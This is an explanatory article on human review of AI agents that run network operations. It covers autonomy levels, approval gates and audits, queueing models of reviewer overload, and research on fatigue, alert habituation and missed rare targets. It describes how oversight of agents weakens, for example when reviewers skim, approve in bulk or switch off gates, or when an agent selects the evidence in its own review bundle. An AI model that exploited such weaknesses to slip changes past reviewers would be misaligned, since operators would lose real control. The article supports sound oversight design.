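# Reviewer Overload, Fatigue and Adaptive Trust in AI-Run Network Operations

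## How AI agents run a network and what people are asked to check

A network operations centre is the team and systems that monitor a communication or cloud network, handle its faults and make changes to it. Its engineers read alarms, trace failures to their causes, set up services for customers and configure routers, servers and radio equipment. Operators have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents. These programs, usually built on a large language model, query monitoring systems, plan several steps and, where the operator allows it, change the network themselves. People then act as reviewers, who judge an agent's proposed actions before they happen or examine what it did afterwards.

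Human review of agents' actions has two weak points. One is overload, when agents produce more actions than reviewers have time to examine. The other is that a reviewer who has approved a long run of harmless actions may also approve a harmful one, and fatigue is one of several possible explanations. Adaptive trust is a family of remedies in which the operator adjusts how much people rely on an agent, and how much the agent may do alone, as evidence about the agent comes in. Very few studies have examined reviewers in network operations, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

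Operators want agents because networks have outgrown the staff who run them. Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025), all but one of whom work at the network equipment vendor Huawei, argue in *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* that manual operation needs large teams of highly trained engineers, repairs take a long time, and people make mistakes, including "review oversights". However, an agent whose changes need approval gives people more reviewing to do.

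### One fault, from alarm to rollback

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 sources, describes the steps operators take to find a fault and change a network. In a hypothetical example of these steps, a link between two cities starts losing packets at two in the morning. The loss disturbs everything downstream, so dozens of devices raise alarms. An agent groups the alarms into one incident and opens a ticket.

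The agent then diagnoses the problem by querying packet counters, device logs, the network map and the record of recent changes. It finds that an engineer changed a routing weight twenty minutes earlier, which pushed traffic onto a link too small to carry it. This explanation may be wrong. According to Bilal and colleagues, the typical failure at this stage is a coherent explanation that is only loosely connected to the system under investigation, so they want the agent to look for contrary evidence and to escalate if doubt remains. The system logs each query with its result, and this log (the "evidence trace") lets someone else retrace the diagnosis.

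So far the agent has only read information. Now it drafts a write action, which would change the network. The draft is a diff, a line-by-line list of what the new configuration would add and remove. In this case, it would restore the old routing weight.

Software outside the agent then checks the draft. Batfish, for instance, models how traffic would flow under a proposed configuration, so engineers can test it before anything reaches a device. They test invariants, which are properties that must hold whatever else changes. For example, every branch office must be able to reach the payment system, and guest traffic must not. The order of changes also matters, because two routers may both end up with correct settings and still send traffic in circles for a minute if one changes before the other.

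If the checks pass, the change may still have to wait at an approval gate until a reviewer accepts or refuses it. An approved change rolls out in stages, first to one router (the canary) and then, after a period of monitoring, to the rest. The plan specifies in advance what would count as trouble, such as packet loss above a given level, and how to restore the previous state (the rollback). The agent may carry out these last steps itself or hand the approved plan to an engineer, depending on how much authority the operator has given it.

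### How much authority an agent has

Bilal and colleagues sort agents by that authority, so the same language model could sit on any of the four rungs of their autonomy ladder. Each rung is defined by the tools an agent may use to read, the tools it may use to write, and the gates that no action can bypass.

| Rung | Reading tools | Writing tools | Mandatory gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, retrieval, summaries, suggested queries | None | Redaction, cited sources, rate limits |
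| Analyst | The same, plus live telemetry and diagnostic tools such as dependency graphs | None | Citations to tool outputs, rules for stopping and escalating, no unsupervised changes |
| Planner–executor | The same | Drafts changes; executes only through approved safe tools | Policy and invariant checks, review of the change, staged rollout, rollback plan |
| Closed-loop controller | Continuous monitoring | Acts alone within a narrow set of permitted actions | Fixed limits on action, automatic rollback, continuous monitors, periodic audits |

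The reviewer's job changes most between the last two rows, from checking a planner–executor's individual changes to auditing a closed-loop controller and responding to alarms. An operator can also move an agent from one level of autonomy to another as its track record grows, and needs separate rules for doing so.

Most published research concerns systems with lower levels of autonomy. Bilal and colleagues could classify 13 operational systems built on language models: one copilot, seven analysts and five planner–executors, four of which were in test environments. None showed broad closed-loop control under independent assurance, and none had gone through a complete evaluation from proposal through independent verification and execution to rollback.

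The telecom industry uses a different scale. TM Forum, its main association for such standards, grades networks from Level 0 (fully manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) explains that the grade depends on whether people or the system do each of five tasks: monitoring what is happening, analysis, decision, execution, and intent (choosing the goal). At Level 4, the system handles the first four, and people share in setting the goal. At Level 3, according to a TM Forum report hosted by Nokia, machines assist with decisions but still rely on human oversight.

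The two scales don't convert neatly, because a TM Forum level describes which tasks software performs but not which gates could stop a bad change. A high level also doesn't remove the reviewer's authority. In a mobile-network specification reproduced in iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, a human-reviewed decision takes precedence over the system's own at every level, including the fifth.

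Most operators are between Levels 2 and 3, according to TM Forum's report of March 2026. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* describes the survey behind the report, which had 125 respondents at 80 companies. Of these respondents, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. These are self-assessments, and TM Forum itself found its evaluation tool too subjective. A recent Accenture study, which Fierce Network also cites, put 79% of telecom companies at Level 0 or 1. These estimates differ too much for readers to rely on any single figure.

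Level 4 announcements are nonetheless common. TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports 53 Level 4 certifications across 20 operators, up from 15 across six. This is compatible with the above because each certificate covers one kind of job in one part of a network. The Australian operator NBN Co earned its certificate for managing a weather effect that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. Its system predicts the problem, applies a fix and rolls it back if necessary, with no human intervention "in the standard operational flow". People still handle what falls outside that flow. Telecoms Tech News reports that the research firm TeckNexus tracked 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

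### Approval, audit and supervision by exception

People can oversee an agent at different moments, and the moment determines what they see and what they can still prevent.

When a change needs approval before it is made, the agent waits for a reviewer. Engineers describe this person as "in the loop" because nothing happens without them. Bilal and colleagues specify that the reviewer should get a review bundle instead of a chat transcript. It holds the diff, the conditions that must be true beforehand, the results of the required checks, the plan for the staged rollout, the triggers and steps for rollback, and pointers into the evidence trace. A reviewer of the routing change would see the old and new weights, a note that no invariant failed, the name of the first router to change, and links to the counters that show the loss. If the agent assembles the bundle, it also selects the evidence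 for its own proposal, so a careful reviewer sometimes has to spend time searching the full trace for what the pointers leave out. The bundle makes a good review possible, but Bilal and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't guarantee one.

An audit takes place after the agent has acted. The auditor sees the same diff and evidence as an approver, but can also see the outcome, including whether packet loss fell, whether the system rolled anything back and whether the same fault returned. Since no agent is waiting, the auditor can also take a sample and spend half an hour on one change. An audit can limit harm, reverse a setting or lead to tighter limits on the agent, but it can't stop the first bad change.

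Under supervision by exception, agents act within set limits and a person steps in when something falls outside them. This person, described as "on the loop", watches the overall state of the network and receives the cases that the system flags. Bilal and colleagues list conditions under which an agent should stop, and most would make sensible flags: a failed check, missing evidence, observations that keep contradicting each other, an exhausted budget of time or queries, or a request that exceeds the agent's authority. The supervisor therefore sees the failed check before the change itself, and a rollback may already be under way. The supervisor does not see cases that aren't flagged, so this form of oversight is only as good as the rule that decides what to flag.

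Some network changes are too numerous for people to approve one by one. According to Fierce Network, T-Mobile's chief technology officer said that its network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026. Approving them at three minutes each would have taken 1,500 hours. Most operators will end up with a mixture, in which routing changes on core routers wait for approval, antenna adjustments go ahead without it, and an auditor checks a sample of both.

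### Why a person is there at all

A sound automated checker guarantees only the properties that somebody wrote down, and only for the network as the model represents it. According to Bilal and colleagues, things can still go wrong because of conditions outside the model, stale evidence, defects in the checker, or equipment that fails to do as instructed. A human reviewer may know about a condition outside the model, such as a concert tonight at the stadium next to the mast.

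Many outages begin with an ordinary change that nobody double-checked. In one that involved no AI agent, an AT&T Mobility employee placed new equipment with a configuration error into the live network during routine maintenance at 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024. Three minutes later the network went into a protective mode and disconnected every device. The outage lasted at least twelve hours, affected more than 125 million registered devices and blocked more than 92 million voice calls, and over 25,000 calls to emergency centres failed.

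The FCC, the US telecom regulator, found in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) that adequate review should have kept a faulty configuration change off AT&T's network. AT&T's procedures required a second engineer to review the configuration, but the "peer review did not take place." One employee made the error and another loaded the change, and AT&T had no adequate control to confirm that anyone had approved it in between.

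The case shows the harm that can follow when a review doesn't happen, but not how well a tired or hurried reviewer would have done. The FCC's conclusion that a review would have caught the error is a judgement, but a reasonable one, because the configuration departed from AT&T's written design procedures and a colleague could have compared the two. Other defences also failed. Laboratory tests missed the error, and the FCC found that proper controls on a neighbouring piece of equipment would have prevented the outage.

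AT&T took nearly two hours to withdraw the change, and most of the remaining outage time went on handling phones that all tried to register again at once. A reviewer who reads "rollback: remove the new element" learns how to undo the setting but little about how to restore the service. AT&T afterwards adopted procedures under which maintenance can't begin until someone confirms the peer review. That November, the FCC notice *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement...* (2024) linked missing reviews and approvals to recent outages in general.

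A second reason for having a person review changes is responsibility. Change records show who requested and who approved each change, and after an outage customers and regulators will want to know who was responsible. This reason holds even if the reviewer catches very few problems, because approval can establish who answers for a change without making it safer.

The third reason is law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the part of the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Further clauses cover interpreting the output, overriding it and stopping the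 system. The article requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only in the case of remote biometric identification. Supervision by exception could therefore satisfy the article for a network agent, if the supervisor can really intervene.

The article doesn't apply to every agent in a network operations centre. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems used as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. An agent that guards against a failure dangerous to people or property may well be a safety component, but one that tunes antennas to save electricity probably isn't. Under an amending law that took effect in July 2026, the duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

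Legal scholars have doubts about the clause on automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act relies on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that courts and regulators would find it hard to enforce a duty to enable "awareness". A provider can put a warning on the approval screen, but it cannot control whether the operator gives its reviewers ten changes an hour or a hundred.

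### A network with 50 agents

In a hypothetical network, an operator runs 50 agents that each propose 12 configuration changes an hour, or 600 in total. Automated rules allow 90% of them and send the rest to people, so the escalation rate (the share of actions that goes to a person) is 10%, or 60 changes an hour. Four reviewers share these at an approval gate, and each change takes three minutes to review properly. The prevalence (the share of changes reaching reviewers that are harmful) is one in 200.

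At these rates, a harmful change reaches the reviewers about once every three hours and twenty minutes. In an eight-hour shift, the four reviewers handle 480 changes, of which two or three are harmful on average. A reviewer who takes an equal share judges 120 changes. If harmful changes arrive at random, that reviewer sees none in slightly more than half of all shifts.

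## Overload: more actions than reviewers have time for

Overload is a state in which review work arrives faster than reviewers can do it properly. It depends on how many changes arrive in an hour, how long a proper review takes and how many reviewers are on duty. Together these give the utilisation, the share of their time that reviewers need for reviewing:

utilisation = arrivals per hour × hours per review ÷ number of reviewers

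In the network with 50 agents, reviewing 60 changes an hour at three minutes each takes three hours of work every hour, so four reviewers are busy 75% of the time. Above 100%, they can't keep up, however good they are. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses the same ratio of work to available time to model an organisation in which people check an AI's drafts, and it also counts rework. An error that a reviewer misses may come back later as a new task for the same people, so reviewers who rush because they are overloaded can add to their own load.

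Fatigue is a separate problem from overload. Even a fully rested reviewer can't keep up with 40 changes an hour, because reviewing them takes two hours. A reviewer who receives only eight an hour has more than half the hour free, but may still catch fewer harmful changes as the shift goes on. Relieving one reviewer's fatigue can also add to the other reviewers' load. If one of the four reviewers takes a break to recover, the other three face the same 60 changes an hour, and their utilisation rises from 75% to 100%.

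### How the wait grows

Even at 75% utilisation some changes have to wait, because they don't arrive evenly. The standard model for this is the M/M/4 queue. The two Ms mean that arrivals and review times are random and "memoryless", and the 4 is the number of reviewers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) uses this type of queue to model the people who handle an AI system's escalated tasks. So does *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which proposes a design for controlling agents while they run.

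The calculation has two steps. First comes the probability that a new change finds all four reviewers busy, which the Erlang C formula gives. Each reviewer can complete 20 reviews an hour, so 60 arrivals keep an average of *a* = 60 ÷ 20 = 3 reviewers busy. With ρ for the utilisation:

probability of waiting = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2 + a³/6 + B), where B = (a⁴/24) ÷ (1 − ρ)

With *a* = 3 and ρ = 0.75, B is 3.375 ÷ 0.25 = 13.5, and the other terms add up to 13, so the probability is 13.5 ÷ 26.5, or 51%. The second step divides this probability by the spare capacity. Four reviewers can complete 80 reviews an hour and 60 changes arrive, so the spare capacity is 20 reviews an hour and the mean wait is 0.51 ÷ 20 hours, or about 1.5 minutes.

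The same calculation for higher escalation rates gives:

| Escalation rate | Changes per hour | Utilisation | Probability of waiting | Mean wait | Mean number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 75% | 51% | 1.5 min | 1.5 |
| 11% | 66 | 82.5% | 64% | 2.8 min | 3 |
| 12% | 72 | 90% | 79% | 5.9 min | 7 |
| 13% | 78 | 97.5% | 95% | 28 min | 37 |
| 14% | 84 | 105% | All, eventually | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

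Raising the escalation rate from 10% to 13% adds 18 reviews an hour, fewer than one more reviewer could handle, but the mean wait rises more than eighteenfold. Spare capacity falls from 20 reviews an hour to two, so a queue that forms by chance takes far longer to clear. An operator could cause this by making its escalation rules slightly more cautious. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a lower escalation rate can be safer.

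These figures assume that most reviews are short and a few are very long, with a mean of three minutes. If every review took exactly three minutes, the waits would be roughly half as long. The figures are also long-run averages, which the queue takes days to reach at 97.5% utilisation. By the end of an eight-hour shift that starts with an empty queue, the mean wait would have reached only about half of the 28 minutes, so a short trial of a 13% escalation rate would understate the long-run wait.

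In a network, the assumption most likely to fail is that changes arrive independently. Suppose a major link fails and each of the 50 agents sends the reviewers one change within a minute. That makes 150 minutes of work, which would take four reviewers about 38 minutes if nothing else arrived. But the usual 60 changes an hour keep coming, so the reviewers can clear only 20 backlogged changes an hour and need two and a half hours to finish. Utilisation over the eight-hour shift rises only from 75% to 83%, so a manager who looks at the shift average would hardly notice the backlog.

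How much a wait matters depends on the action awaiting review. Besanson treats an escalation as ineffective if the reviewer will probably reach it too late for anyone to undo the action. At an approval gate the action hasn't happened yet, so the limit is how long the network can tolerate the fault that the change would repair. A 28-minute wait is harmless for a change that saves electricity but could be serious for one that restores emergency calls.

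### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots have long asked how many machines one person can look after. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by how long a person can neglect it. The number of robots that one person can operate at once is the fan-out, which Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related to the time a robot stays active and the time each interaction takes. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the formula in this form:

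fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can run before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. The 1 stands for the robot the person is attending to. Each agent in the example sends reviewers 1.2 changes an hour, or one every 50 minutes. Each review takes three minutes and the agent runs alone for the other 47, so the fan-out is 47 ÷ 3 + 1, or 16.7 agents per reviewer. Four reviewers could supervise 66 agents.

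The 50 agents are 75% of that limit (66.7 before rounding down). This matches the utilisation because the fan-out is the number of agents that would keep a person busy 100% of the time. Using the fan-out as a target therefore means planning for full utilisation, and the queue becomes unmanageable well before that point.

Cummings and Mitchell raised this objection and added waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. They counted both queueing and the time before an operator notices that a vehicle needs help. They tested this in a simulation where people supervised four drones, each with a list of targets and deadlines. Including waits reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice problems. The number still fell by 36% under a highly automated form of supervision by exception, which should have reduced queueing. Unnoticed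 problems probably matter less at an approval gate, where requests appear in a list.

In the example, the 1.5-minute mean wait alone lowers the fan-out to 47 ÷ 4.5 + 1, or 11.4 agents per reviewer. Each reviewer has 12.5, so by this measure the network already has slightly too many agents. This measure seems too strict, since a 90-second wait for approval of a routine change is hardly a failure.

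Studies disagree on whether fan-out estimates are too high or too low. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator believes it can, and finds that the two most common models overestimate fan-out. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the largest team a person could manage was never smaller than the fan-out, and was sometimes larger. This is probably because robots need help at irregular intervals, so extra robots can fill an operator's idle moments, though the robots then wait longer. Fan-out is useful for a first estimate, but it isn't enough on its own to set staffing.

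According to Cummings and Mitchell, several studies of people supervising automated systems found that performance drops significantly above 70% utilisation. The four reviewers in the example are at 75%. To reach 70%, they would have to receive no more than 56 changes an hour, which means an escalation rate of about 9.3%. The threshold comes from tasks such as directing simulated vehicles, and nobody has established it for reviewing configuration changes, but it is a better planning figure than 100%.

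Some more recent evidence comes from software developers who run several coding agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at a time. One spread small, isolated jobs across 20 sessions, as the fan-out formula would suggest for work that needs little attention. Much like the drone operators, the developers missed moments when an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer.

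Long and colleagues then gave 16 developers a planning tool and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. In short coding tasks, the developers completed 63% more tickets per unit of time and supervised one more agent at peak, on average. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents. A better dashboard can thus let each person supervise more agents without making the agents' work easier to check.

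### When many agents fail together

The fan-out formula and the queueing model both treat agents as independent. Agents in one network often aren't, because they may read the same monitoring system, run on the same language model and react to the same broken link. When a shared cause sets off all 50, their neglect times end in the same minute, and the average of 47 minutes is no use to the operator. The outcome then depends on how many changes the reviewers can judge in time. With a deadline of 15 minutes, each of the four reviewers can examine five changes properly, which covers 20 of the 50.

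Cummings and Mitchell's formula includes queueing waits, which arise when several vehicles need help at nearly the same time. These waits come closest to what happens when a fault affects every machine at once. But the simulated drones were independent, so the experiment doesn't show how people cope with such a fault.

A shared cause can also make the work easier. If 50 agents propose the same correction for the same fault, a reviewer who recognises this can examine one change thoroughly and then confirm that the others match. But if the cause lies in the agents themselves, such as a faulty model update or stale monitoring data, most of the 50 changes may be harmful. A reviewer who still assumes the usual rate of one harmful change in 200 would then misjudge most of the batch.

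*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. Adding agents increases the number of actions and can also lengthen each review, because the reviewer may have to piece together the reasoning behind one action from the logs of several agents that passed work to each other. In the example, one extra minute per review raises the four reviewers' utilisation from 75% to 100%, even though the number of changes stays the same.

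According to Reid and colleagues, saturation can go unnoticed for a long time before any particular failure gets through. They attribute the resulting decline in scrutiny to a combination of over-trust, decision fatigue, disengagement and gradual loss of skill. These problems plausibly accompany overload, but extra staff would fix only the shortage of time. The framework doesn't specify how many agents it takes to reach saturation, and a general number would mean little because 50 agents that tune antennas place different demands on reviewers than 50 that change core routers.

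### Alarm floods in control rooms

Refineries and chemical plants faced this problem decades ago with alarms. Two documents guide their practice: EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) puts their targets into one table. In normal operation, an operator's console should produce about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than two in that time is poor. An alarm flood starts when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in a flood. EEMUA has since published a fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

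The normal target is based on handling time. The IChemE Safety Centre explains that an operator takes ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant respond. Each reviewer in the example receives 2.5 changes every ten minutes, which would be poor for alarms, but a review takes only three minutes. Network operators can therefore use the same method to derive a limit from the time that proper handling takes, but they can't copy the alarm limit itself. The IChemE Safety Centre also advises other industries to recalibrate the figures.

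On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires occurred at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The UK's Health and Safety Executive reported in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that an excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also found other causes: a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, the screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but wouldn't have corrected the false valve reading. Similarly, giving a network reviewer plenty of time wouldn't correct a misleading review bundle.

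Alarm rates can also be too high on ordinary days. According to the oil and gas safety group HPOG, after explosions killed two people at an Australian gas plant in 1998, investigators found that control-room operators had routinely ignored alarms. The plant produced 300 to 400 alarms a day, or between two and three every ten minutes, just above the level that now counts as poor under the guidance. During one incident it produced 8,500, about 12 a minute. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators can manage ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple.

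Measurements from today's network operations centres are scarce, and those from security operations centres, which watch for cyberattacks, are weak. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) gives second-hand figures from a global study in which security teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. The paper also reports that up to 99% of alerts can be false alarms, but elsewhere puts the upper figure at 80%. Both are maximums rather than averages, so an operator can't use them to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

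The daily count still gives a sense of scale. At three minutes each, 4,484 alerts would take 224 hours, or 28 people working an eight-hour shift without a break. Few teams could do that, so most would have to ignore many alerts or spend only seconds on each. Ignoring an alert leaves the network as it was, but a change that nobody examines at an approval gate either keeps waiting or goes through unchecked.

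### What overloaded teams do

According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a fleet of coding agents can raise its output "until reviewers skim, queues stall, or teams weaken the gate". Teams can also approve changes in bulk. Each of these reactions can look like an improvement on a dashboard.

An escalation rate of 14% sends the four reviewers 84 changes an hour, which puts them at 105% utilisation. If they cut each review from three minutes to two, utilisation falls to 70% and the mean wait to less than a minute. The dashboard then shows more reviews per person, short waits and a human approval on every change. It doesn't show what the reviewers stopped doing to save that minute, such as searching the evidence trace for something the agent had left out.

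If reviewers keep to three minutes per review and let the queue grow, they complete 80 reviews an hour, the most they can do, so a chart of completed reviews is at its peak while the backlog grows. An average wait that covers only completed reviews understates the problem, because it omits the changes still in the queue. Meanwhile, the network keeps changing, and a diff that an agent drafted an hour ago may no longer suit it.

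Bulk approval empties the queue immediately. It also produces an approval rate close to 100%, which a manager could take as a sign that the agents are reliable. If one change in 200 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.5% of the time. The harmful changes may not cause a visible fault for weeks.

Switching off the review gate improves the figures most, because changes no longer wait for approval and a larger share are made without human intervention. Operators like to report that larger share as progress towards autonomy. Exempting some changes from review can be sensible if someone has established that they carry little risk, but exempting them only because the queue is long leaves the risk unchanged.

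Reid and colleagues recommend that operators decide in advance how much review each person can sustain at each level of risk. When the load exceeds that, the system should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. They also recommend tracking the age of the queue, the time spent on each item, how often reviewers overrule an agent and how many planted errors they catch. Queue age would reveal a growing backlog, and time per item would reveal skimming and bulk approval. To detect a gate that someone has switched off, an operator would also have to count the changes that never reached a reviewer.

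## Why reviewers with enough time still miss problems

Extra staff can eliminate overload, but a reviewer with three full minutes for each change can still approve a harmful one. Psychologists have studied such misses since the 1940s, mostly in people who watch radar screens, fly aircraft, read X-rays or screen baggage. They have proposed at least five causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

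### Two ways to miss half the harmful changes

Signal detection theory describes any task in which a person has to tell signals from noise. Suppose a reviewer feels some level of suspicion about each change and rejects the change if that level passes a threshold. Harmful changes raise more suspicion on average than harmless ones, but the levels overlap because some harmful changes look routine and some harmless ones look odd.

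Sensitivity (written d′) is how well the reviewer tells harmful from harmless. It is the distance between the average suspicion for the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the threshold, or how much suspicion it takes to refuse. If the average harmless change scores 0 and suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, three reviewers might perform like this:

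| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Criterion | Harmful changes stopped | Harmless changes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Reluctant to refuse | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Poor at telling them apart | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

The last two reviewers both miss half the harmful changes, so the detection rate alone can't distinguish them. Their refusals of harmless changes can. An operator who knows both rates can work out the sensitivity by converting each into standard deviations (z) and subtracting:

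d′ = z(harmful changes stopped) − z(harmless changes refused)

For the attentive reviewer this is 1 − (−1) = 2. That reviewer also refuses about 19 harmless changes in a shift of 120, while the reluctant reviewer refuses about three. Colleagues waiting for their changes will probably prefer the reluctant reviewer.

The criterion that minimises the total cost of errors depends on how rare harmful changes are:

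criterion = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln(harmless changes per harmful one × cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a wrong approval)

In the network with 50 agents, there are 199 harmless changes for each harmful one. If both errors are equally bad, the best criterion for a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 is 1 + ½ ln 199, or about 3.6. A reviewer who uses it makes very few errors but stops only 5% of the harmful changes. The best criterion returns to 1 only if a wrong approval is 199 times as bad as a wrong refusal. An outage may well be that much worse than a short delay, but reviewers hear about wrong refusals every day and may go months without an outage.

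The theory treats suspicion as given, but reviewers have to look for reasons to be suspicious. A reviewer who stops reading after the first screen will have low sensitivity for that change, however skilled they are.

### Long watches

The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could keep a proper watch, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth designed an experiment. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved one step a second round a blank dial, and they reported when it jumped a double step. This happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred steps. Mackworth reported in 1948 that accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

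This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Shorter sessions, breaks and feedback all reduced it. Researchers have since found it in other tasks, including cyber intrusion detection and industrial process control. They have explained it both as a loss of sensitivity and as a growing reluctance to report anything (a higher criterion, in signal detection terms).

A jump of the pointer is brief, but a configuration diff stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening. The vigilance decrement therefore threatens a supervisor "on the loop", who may look away at the wrong time, more directly than it threatens an approver. An approver who loses concentration can reread the line if they notice the lapse.

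### Repeated alerts

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. Hospitals are a natural place to look for it because prescribing software interrupts clinicians with warnings. By earlier counts, clinicians dismiss between 49% and 96% of them, which is known as "alert fatigue". Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) describe two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians may have too much information to pick out the useful warnings, or each warning may lose its effect through repeated exposure alone.

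To compare these explanations, Ancker and colleagues studied three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings. The number of patients or visits a clinician had made no difference to how often they accepted reminders. However, acceptance was 30% less likely with each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

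Ancker and colleagues' results fit better with clinicians learning that repeated reminders rarely contain anything new than with exposure alone wearing them down. A clinician who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed 88% of its later appearances for that patient. If exposure alone were the cause, clinicians should have responded well to a new reminder at first and then less and less, but this happened with only one of six new reminders. That reminder concerned flu vaccination, and responses probably fell because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are a small sample, however, and an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite found that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

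Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they dismissed alerts that were irrelevant to their role or that popped up when they had opened a patient's chart for something else.

Approving a change at an approval gate is the equivalent of dismissing a warning. A reviewer who has approved the same adjustment to the same router nine times will probably read the tenth less closely. Ancker and colleagues could not separate justified dismissals from mistaken ones, so the hospital records can't show how many problems such a reviewer would miss. They also measured workload by the year, so their null result provides little evidence about the end of a long shift.

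### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool in a clutter of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did, a difference known as the low-prevalence effect. They also decided much faster that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare.

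Experts also miss more problems when problems are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested specialists who read breast X-rays. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers that appeared in their normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. The images were equally difficult in both cases, so the setting must explain the difference.

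One kind of target can be rare even if targets in general aren't. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a game about finding illegal items spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. If the harmful changes in the example network fall evenly into ten kinds, each kind makes up one in 2,000 of the changes a reviewer sees, or 0.05%.

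When targets are rare, people usually make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections, as Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. This suggests that they raise their criterion and also give up the search sooner. The formula above predicts the higher criterion. It also implies that higher stakes should lower the criterion again, but in practice they may not lower it enough. In the experiments reported in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, how often a target appeared affected searchers more than how much they earned for finding it. Reminding reviewers that outages are expensive may therefore do little.

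Making people take longer has not solved the problem either. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed attempts, including a compulsory delay before searchers could answer and feedback from an eye tracker on which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. Requiring every network review to last three minutes would closely resemble the compulsory delay.

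Reviewers may miss some problems because they answer too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses, which people correct if they get the chance. An approver can correct a mistaken approval only until the change runs, so a short pause before execution might let approvers fix some of these mistakes.

A more recent explanation, mind wandering, overlaps with the vigilance decrement. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls 1,420 times. The T was present in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

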